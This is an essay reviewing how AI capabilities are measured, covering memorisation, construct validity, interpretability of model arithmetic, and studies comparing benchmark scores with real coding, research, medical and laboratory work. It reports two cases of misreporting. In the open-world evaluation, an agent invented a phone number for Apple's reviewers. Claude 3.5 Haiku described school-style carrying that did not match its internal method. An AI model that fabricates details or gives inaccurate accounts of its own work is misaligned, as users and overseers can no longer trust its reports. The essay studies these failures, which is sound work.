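| Recall | A multiplication table up to 12 × 12 | 13 × 12 |
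| A cue that happens to go with the answer | Judging a skin lesion by whether there is a ruler in the photograph | A cancer photographed without a ruler |
| A collection of partial rules | Finding 36 + 59 from its rough size and its last digit | Sums for which the rules leave two candidates |
| A general procedure | Adding column by column and carrying | Occasional slips |

The multiplication table example comes from *Representation in large language models* (2025). *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) describes a real case of recall, citing a finding that GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of cause-and-effect problems.

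In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes an AI system that had learned to recognise malignant skin cancers in photographs. One important cue it used was the presence of a ruler, which was less common in photographs of harmless growths. Suppose 90% of the malignant lesions and 10% of the harmless ones have a ruler beside them. A system that looked only for rulers would be right 90% of the time. It would do just as well on new photographs from the same clinic, so keeping some photographs back for testing wouldn't reveal the problem. If patients sent in their own photographs, without rulers, the system would classify every cancer as harmless.

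Text can contain cues too. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. According to Harding and Sharadin, three simple rules largely explain its success. One was to accept a conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, so that "the dog chased the cat" would imply "the cat chased the dog". Researchers wrote examples for which the rules give the wrong answer, and BERT did worse on them.

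### Block's lookup table

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block took recall to its extreme. The target of Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* was the view that intelligence, at least in conversation, is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. There is a limit to what people can type in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
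2. A large team could in principle list all the conversations in which one side's replies are sensible.
3. A simple machine could store the list, find a conversation that starts the same way as the current one, and print the next reply.
4. That machine would reply sensibly to anything a person typed during the hour.
5. The machine is not intelligent, because it only retrieves replies that its programmers thought of.
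6. So the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence, which depends partly on how a system produces its replies.

A critic is most likely to reject the fifth step. Block defends it with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence that he is brilliant himself. Block accepts that Martians with mental processes very different from ours could be intelligent, but objects that the table's processing is too simple, while admitting to having no full account of what richer processing would be. *Behaviorism and psychologism* rejects the argument, holding that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

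Another objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block estimated that there are roughly 10^15 meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour of conversation contains about 100 sentences, which gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 possible conversations. Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, calculated how long such a machine could keep up a conversation. Speech carries about 17 bits of information per second, so each extra second multiplies the necessary storage by about 100,000. A machine the size of the universe that stored one bit in every Planck volume, an unrealistically high density, would run out of storage after about 37 seconds. Allowing for the time signals take to cross the machine reduces this to 27 seconds. A machine one mile in radius with more realistic storage would last less than six seconds.

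Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible. If intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly, even an imaginary machine couldn't have one without the other. This is a good defence of a claim about the concept of intelligence, but it gives testers no reason to suspect that a real system is a giant table.

Yan and colleagues drew their sums from about 3 × 10^38 pairs of numbers. At Shieber's more realistic density, a table of all the answers would take up about twenty times the volume of the Earth, so testers can conclude that a model that does well on random sums from that range isn't looking them all up. They can't rule out lookup this way when the test is small and public, because a table of answers to 70 published problems needs only 70 entries.

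*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this contrast into a measure called intelligence density. For a lookup table, it is the logarithm of the number of entries, divided by the total storage, so it falls towards zero as the table grows. By this measure, Block's machine has almost no intelligence, even if its replies are convincing.

### Capability as reliable success

Harding and Sharadin give the way an answer is produced a smaller role. They hold that a model can do something if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it is, in effect, trying. A model counts as trying to add if "it is adding" explains its output better than any alternative, so this definition doesn't assume that the model has intentions.

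Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, then asks for 23 + 34. The model's answer, 57, is correct, but it is better explained by the instruction than by addition. A tester can check this in two ways:

- Change something that matters to the sum, such as 23 to 24. If the model is adding, its answer should change.
- Change something that doesn't matter, such as "+" to "plus". If the model is adding, its answer should stay the same.

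The tester then discards the outputs that fail the check and calculates the success rate on the rest. A tester could abuse this. If a model gets 60 of 100 problems right, and the tester decides afterwards that 30 of the 40 failures were not real attempts, the success rate rises from 60% to 86%. Harding and Sharadin therefore want testers to define the check in advance, and to be wary when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of problems.

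Their account can credit a system with a capability even if its method is crude. They imagine a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries only because he has memorised which are which. If he has memorised every vase, they think it is fair to say he can detect forgeries. If he knows only the vases that one auctioneer handles, he can do the job for that auctioneer but lacks the general ability.

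Block's view is compatible with Harding and Sharadin's, because intelligence and capability are different. Block's machine could be capable of an hour's conversation without being intelligent. Mastery is closer to capability than to intelligence, since it means reliably solving the full range of problems. A system that stored every answer would meet that standard.

How a system reaches its answers still matters as evidence. Testers can try only a small sample of problems, and how well they should expect the system to do on the rest depends on how it solved the sample. Harding and Sharadin accept that testers can't determine the best explanation of an output from behaviour alone and may have to look inside the model.

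### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows about a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses it on a given occasion. A native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" has made a slip but still knows the past tense of "swim".

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) applies the distinction to AI and borrows a method from research on infants and animals of removing a possible obstacle and testing again. For example, babies stare longer, as if surprised, when psychologists show them objects floating without support. This suggests that they know things fall, and that they drop their toys because of poor motor control.

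Sometimes a failure remains after a possible obstacle is removed. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but this might only be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers therefore tried to teach American Sign Language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more likely that chimpanzees lack the underlying ability for language.

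An AI system's performance can overstate or understate its competence. The skin-cancer system succeeded partly without the skill it seemed to have. Other systems have the skill but fail because of the prompt, the tools or a limit on output. GPT-6 Astra, for example, failed on many ARC-AGI-3 games when the setup discarded its reasoning. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) adds that a single failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or an error in the program that extracts the answer.

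A failed level is weak evidence that a system lacks a skill until the tester has tried to remove obstacles in the prompt, tools and budget. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, reliable success under one set of conditions can be enough to show a capability, but failure under one set leaves open whether the model would succeed under another. The tester can never try every set of conditions, but a failure becomes more convincing with each reasonable change that makes no difference.

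Testers can also be too generous. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* warns that anyone who blames a failure on outside limits needs independent evidence of those limits, since otherwise every failure could be explained away. Some kinds of help also supply the skill being tested, as a calculator does in an arithmetic exam, where in a physics exam it would only remove an obstacle.

### Explaining a concept and misapplying it

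Mancoridis and colleagues use the term *potemkin understanding* for cases where a model defines a concept correctly but misapplies it. The name comes from the fake villages supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme but wrote lines that didn't rhyme, then recognised that they didn't.

After defining a concept correctly, models failed to produce an example of it between 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 62% (Qwen2-VL) of the time, but each model produced only one example per concept, so these figures are uncertain by about 9 percentage points. Some tasks also added other requirements. A prompt could ask for an example of a literary technique that involved friendship, used dialogue and included the word "gravity", so a model might understand the technique but fail because it missed one of the other requirements.

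*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that students also memorise definitions they can't apply. The study it criticises has no human comparison group, so it can't show how unusual the models were. The post's guess is that people would fail less often than the models did.

The post also criticizes the study for doubling its error rates. The study did double the rate for judging examples, reporting about 28% as 0.55. But it didn't double the rates for producing and editing examples, so the post is wrong to halve those too.

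Mancoridis and colleagues also checked whether the models were consistently wrong or contradicted themselves. They asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it separately whether its answer was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, did so 1.5% of the time. Such inconsistency is therefore probably much rarer in current models.

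In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades differed from what they should have been 31% of the time, and models trained to reason did no better than the others. The study takes this as a lower bound on misunderstanding, but ordinary mistakes could produce much of it. A model that answers correctly 90% of the time and grades correctly 90% of the time will mark its own answers wrong in

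0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18%

of cases, if the two kinds of mistake are independent.

The study is good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models could use a concept, but weaker evidence that they misunderstood concepts in ways no person would. To find out whether a model can use a concept, a tester should include problems that require using it.

### Inside models that add

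Researchers can sometimes learn how a model reaches an answer by examining its internal calculations. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues did this for a small network that added numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes how the same network memorised answers before it learned a general method.

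The method treats numbers as angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is one full turn and 60°, and 60° is 2 o'clock. To add a and b, the network gave each possible answer c a score built from terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for a few whole numbers k. Each term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. This works for every pair of numbers, including those that the network never saw in training.

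Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), found that the language models they studied did arithmetic by combining many simple patterns, rather than by using a complete procedure or a memorised table. Many neurons each responded to one pattern, such as the answer lying within a certain range, and made the matching answers more likely. The right answer became the most likely because it matched the most patterns.

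*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 paper by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, showed how a few such rules can be enough. It traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum roughly, while another computed its last digit, 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, such as 88 to 97, only 95 ends in 5, so the answer is exact. If it narrows the sum only to the twenty numbers from 83 to 102, both 85 and 95 end in 5, and the model may be wrong by exactly ten, as if it had dropped a carry.

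When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A model's own account is therefore not good evidence of how it reached an answer.

Also in 2025, Kantamneni and Tegmark reported in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three medium-sized language models add by a kind of rotation, much like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. This finding can fit with partial rules, because an exact procedure can be one part of a larger collection of rules. For example, finding the last digit of a sum is addition on a clock with ten hours.

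All this research is about sums that a model does without writing out its working or running a program. The models of 2026 can do both, and testers can read the transcript. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that when a test has become too easy to separate models by score, its transcripts still contain evidence of how capable the models are. In some domains, that evidence was in the models' reasoning and use of tools, but not in their messages. The way a system solves easy problems can therefore help predict how it will do on harder ones.

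### Pattern matching and real skill

Real skill is hard to separate from mere pattern matching, whether in a model or in a child doing column addition. The child recalls that 7 + 5 is 12 from a memorised set of single-digit sums and uses a general rule for carrying. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar point about everyday thinking, much of which relies on experience rather than explicit rules.

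What matters for mastery is how much of the domain the method covers. Suppose a system has twelve partial rules, each of which gives the right answer to 30% of familiar problems, independently of the others. If the system answers correctly whenever at least one rule applies, it will solve

1 − 0.7^12 = 98.6%

of those problems. On an unfamiliar type of problem, each rule might work only 5% of the time, and the system would solve 1 − 0.95^12 = 46%. A system with a general procedure and a 1.4% chance of a slip would have the same score on the familiar problems and keep it on the unfamiliar ones.

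If the second system answered each problem three times and gave the most common answer, its error rate on familiar problems would also fall from 1.4% to about 0.06%. This wouldn't help the system with partial rules, because it fails the same problems every time.

A collection of rules that reliably covered a whole domain would amount to mastery of it, however untidy the rules were. When coverage is incomplete, "98.6% mastered" can be misleading, because the failures may all be of one kind. In a test of drug doses, for example, the failed 1.4% could be all the doses for newborns.

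Knowing the method helps a tester find such gaps. For example, the small models that Baeumel and colleagues studied looked ahead only one column, which made it possible to predict which sums they would often get wrong. A tester who knew only the models' average scores would have had no reason to try those sums in particular.

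## Whether test levels predict performance outside the test

Knowing how a system works out its answers helps testers predict which other test problems it will solve, but an employer needs to predict how well it will do work that isn't on the test. Suppose a tax office is considering an AI system that has passed the top level of a reasoning test. The office can treat the pass as evidence of skill at filling in tax forms only if systems that score higher on the test also make fewer mistakes on the forms. Measurement specialists call this relationship *criterion validity*.

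The direct way to check whether test levels predict performance outside the test is to run several systems on both the test and the outside work, but few people do this. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), a study of common-sense tests, calls the relationship between test scores and later usefulness "relatively unmapped". It also raises the question of whether a specialised test adds anything to what a general measure of capability already predicts. ADeLe's ratings predict success on new benchmarks fairly well, but this doesn't show that they predict performance outside tests.

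### Three accounts of construct validity

Criterion validity is one kind of evidence for construct validity, and theorists disagree about what construct validity requires. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three accounts.

In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed that a skill gets its meaning from its relations to other skills and to observable results. They called these relations a *nomological network*. One such network predicts that good reasoners have good working memory and that reasoning is separate from emotional intelligence. A reasoning test is valid to the extent that its scores fit those predictions.

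From 1989, Samuel Messick and later Michael Kane asked instead whether a particular use of the scores has enough support. The tax office would need an argument that the test problems resemble its forms, that the system would score about the same next month, and that staff could catch the remaining mistakes. The same score might be good enough for choosing between two systems but not for letting either work unsupervised. The five premises needed to infer mastery from a pass form an argument of this kind.

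In Denny Borsboom's 2004 account, a test measures a skill if the skill exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, as temperature makes the mercury rise in a thermometer. The skin-cancer system that looked for rulers shows how a test can fail this condition, since the rulers caused much of the system's score.

### The case for a network, and Borsboom's objection

Freiesleben prefers the network account for LLMs. The causal account requires researchers to show that reasoning exists inside a model, and so far they have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks such as addition or recalling facts about Paris. The argument-based account avoids that problem but does little to define "reasoning", and Kane himself accepted that claims about abstract skills usually need a network to support them.

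Building a network has four steps:

1. List the tasks that make up the skill, such as continuing sequences and solving syllogisms, and predict how the skill relates to others.
2. Write a test for each task, and check that it represents the task and predicts real results.
3. Give all the tests to many models, and compare the correlations with the predictions.
4. If they disagree, revise the tests or the network.

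Step 3 is much easier with AI than with people, because a model can take hundreds of tests without getting tired. Step 4 is harder. If reasoning scores are unrelated to memory scores, the reasoning test may be bad, or reasoning in LLMs may not depend on memory as it does in people. Freiesleben would usually suspect the test first.

Borsboom objects that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size." Many different things could occupy the same place in a network, so a good fit doesn't show which of them a test measures. Freiesleben replies that a real common cause would produce correlations, so a good fit is at least necessary. Even without such a cause, a good fit gives some reason to describe models with words like "reasoning".

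That reply is weaker for LLMs than it would be for people, because model size affects almost every score. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the "capabilities" researchers extract from correlated benchmark scores can be little more than stand-ins for size. If reasoning and memory scores each correlate at 0.9 with size and have no other connection, they will still correlate at 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with each other, and a network that predicted a strong link between them would seem to pass. Kearns's statistical model separates size from capability and predicted scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than the existing method based on scaling laws.

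Test format can mislead in the same way. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which covers 56 benchmarks and 53 models, reports that benchmarks with a similar format sometimes correlate more strongly with each other than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. Comparing a new benchmark with an old one also proves little if nobody has validated the old one.

A network can help settle what a test measures, but an employer still needs an argument that the test suits a particular use. The two approaches are compatible. Freiesleben also wants evidence that a reasoning score predicts skill with tax forms before anyone uses the score to choose a system for that job.

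### How 445 benchmarks chose and scored their problems

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how researchers build language-model benchmarks. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences, nearly all published between 2018 and 2024, and a keyword search left 2,189. An AI model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each:

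| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some problems at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Chose problems only by convenience | 12.3% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

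Nearly half of the definitions were of contested concepts such as "harmlessness", so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most researchers would accept. Either 27% or 39% of the benchmarks made at least some use of convenience sampling, which means using whatever problems are easily available. The share is uncertain because the review words this figure in two ways.

Building a test from problems that are easy to obtain can limit what its scores predict, because those problems often share an unusual feature. For example, contests such as the AIME ban calculators, so problem writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on those problems doesn't predict how well it will handle the numbers in a company's accounts.

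When two experts reviewed the same article, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale like Cohen's kappa. The percentages are therefore approximate, but they are low enough to show that most benchmark authors hadn't compared their results with a more realistic setting.

### Code that passes the tests

Software is a good field for comparing benchmark scores with performance on real work, because open-source maintainers routinely decide whether to accept changes to their projects. Automatic tests check only whether the code behaves correctly in the cases someone thought to test.

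METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, close to the rate predicted by its time horizon of about an hour, so these tasks were not unusually hard for it. METR staff then read 15 of its solutions and found that none was usable without changes.

The gap between 38% and zero is uncertain because only four of those 15 solutions had passed the tests, and zero out of four is compatible with a true acceptance rate as high as 53%. The reviewers' reasons are more informative. All four solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a typical task.

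A larger study followed in March. METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects to review 296 AI-written changes without telling them who or what wrote each one. The changes came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, and covered 95 of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the highest approval rate anyone could expect and divided each model's rate by it. A model with a 34% approval rate received an adjusted score of 34/68 = 50%.

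Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the automatic tests. On average, the models scored 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work, and 35 points lower without the adjustment. Some rejected changes were only untidy, but others didn't fix the problem or broke other code.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets feedback and tries again. Better instructions might have fixed much of the untidiness, and the models are also more than a year old. But someone who read a score of 60% as "resolves 60% of real issues" would have expected far too much of them.

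### Engineering without a research result

Maintainers can judge a small change fairly quickly, but research is harder to grade because a study can run perfectly and still not answer its question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the graders had spent months on the same questions.

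Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus computing resources for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck on technical errors.

The original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas but dropped them after small, weak experiments. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both used less than half of their model budget.

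The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human graders later raised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats and didn't rethink their approach. A test of spotting flaws in papers, or of engineering alone, would therefore have been a poor guide to whether these agents could write a good paper.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approaches. Anonymous review has problems too. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if reviewed again. The study also used only two questions, although GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways on one of them. The study is good evidence that the models of mid-2026 were not equally good at engineering and research judgement, but it doesn't show how often an agent would succeed on research questions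 in general.

### Licensing questions and hospital patients

Many claims about AI in medicine are based on questions from the US medical licensing exam. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* that testers should first check whether those questions predict performance on real cases, because exam boards refined the questions by observing people.

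To show that such a check is possible, the researchers took questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the exam, and matched each one to ten hospital cases in which the correct answer (a drug or a diagnosis) appeared in the doctor's plan. The last column of this table follows from the other three:

| Model | Exam questions | Hospital cases | Cases matched to questions it got right | Cases matched to questions it got wrong |
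|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | About 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | About 39% |

GPT-4 did only about three points better on hospital cases matched to exam questions it had answered correctly than on cases matched to questions it had missed, so its exam answers barely predicted how it did on the matching cases. Llama 3's exam answers were better predictors. Across all seven models compared, exam and hospital scores had a correlation of about −0.06, though seven models are too few to rule out a real link.

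Some of the fall has ordinary explanations. Only the exam offers a choice of answers, GPT-4 often gave no answer when shown the real notes, and two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. These models are old, so the figures don't show how well current AI handles patients.

A newer benchmark has the same pattern within its own levels. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tested ten models on 1,536 problems written by physicians in three levels, with a maximum score of 1:

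| Level | Range of scores |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of medical guidelines | 0.975–0.997 |
| Standardised clinical scenarios | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real-world laboratory scenarios | 0.182–0.447 |

The models' ranking changed from level to level, so the model that scores highest on knowledge of the guidelines isn't necessarily the best choice for interpreting a patient's results. On the real-world scenarios, the models were fairly good at picking out the relevant clinical information (0.770 on average) but poor at matching it to evidence (0.165). Even the top level is a written test, and the paper doesn't present its scores as evidence of clinical effectiveness.

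The benefit to a patient can also depend on how someone uses the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, members of the public used three older LLMs to work through medical scenarios. In all 20 comparisons, GPT-4o scored higher on related exam questions than its users did on the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. A better exam score wouldn't help if users leave out an important symptom or ignore good advice. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that testers should state what they assume about users and outcomes, since no benchmark can settle some of those assumptions.

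### Biology questions and laboratory work

In AISI's December 2025 report, the best models scored about 61% on biology questions on which people with PhD-level expertise scored 38%. AISI also found that the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for non-experts with only the internet.

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading LLMs of the time with some safety filters switched off. The participants worked alone on laboratory tasks over eight weeks.

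Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This difference could easily be due to chance. So few people in either group succeeded that the result is also compatible with AI multiplying the success rate by 2.6 or cutting it by three-quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without.

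Partial results were more favourable to AI. In growing cells, the easiest core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

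AISI's scores and the trial's results can both be accurate, because AISI tested how well models answer an expert's questions, while the trial measured how much they helped beginners. The beginners had to know what to ask, recognise bad advice and do the work by hand. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe.

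The trial may understate how much AI could help more practised users. In METR (2026), one of the trial's organisers points out that the results reflect both a model's ability and the participants' skill in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. AISI also says that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used it more did better. Hong and colleagues found no such effect of heavier use in the cell task.

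Neither the trial nor AISI's report covers the models of late 2026. It is hard to keep trials current. This one cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR's account suggests running trials about twice a year and using the results to check the benchmarks that testers can run on every new model.

### Open-world evaluations

Evaluators can find out what a test leaves out with fewer resources by giving an agent one real job and closely studying what it does. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) call this an *open-world evaluation* in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*. The job typically involves real users or services and would take a person days or weeks. People may step in when the agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill under test, and the evaluators read the record of its actions instead of relying on an average score.

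For their own example, the researchers asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent succeeded, but it needed help once, avoidably, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. It also made up a phone number for Apple's reviewers, which a test of the finished app would not have revealed. The job cost about $1,000. Building the app accounted for $25 of that, and nearly all the rest went on checking whether Apple had approved it.

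Such evaluations can also correct scores that are too low, because a person can help the agent past obstacles, such as a website asking it to prove it is human. But the more often people step in, the harder it is to tell how much of the result is the agent's own work.

A single success shows with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 5%, by the same calculation as for perfect scores on a level. Showing a rate of at least 95% would take 59 successes in a row on different jobs, which would cost about $59,000 at the price of the iPhone app. Anthropic's experiment in which agents built a compiler (a program that translates code for a computer to run) cost about $20,000, so 59 projects of that size would cost nearly $1.2 million.

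Kapoor and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations as a complement to benchmarks, which are much better for comparing systems. Open-world evaluations run each agent only once or twice, so luck can easily outweigh the difference between two agents. Repeating a run later doesn't fully solve this, because the internet changes in the meantime. An agent asked to publish an app next year may find an account online of how another agent did it this year.
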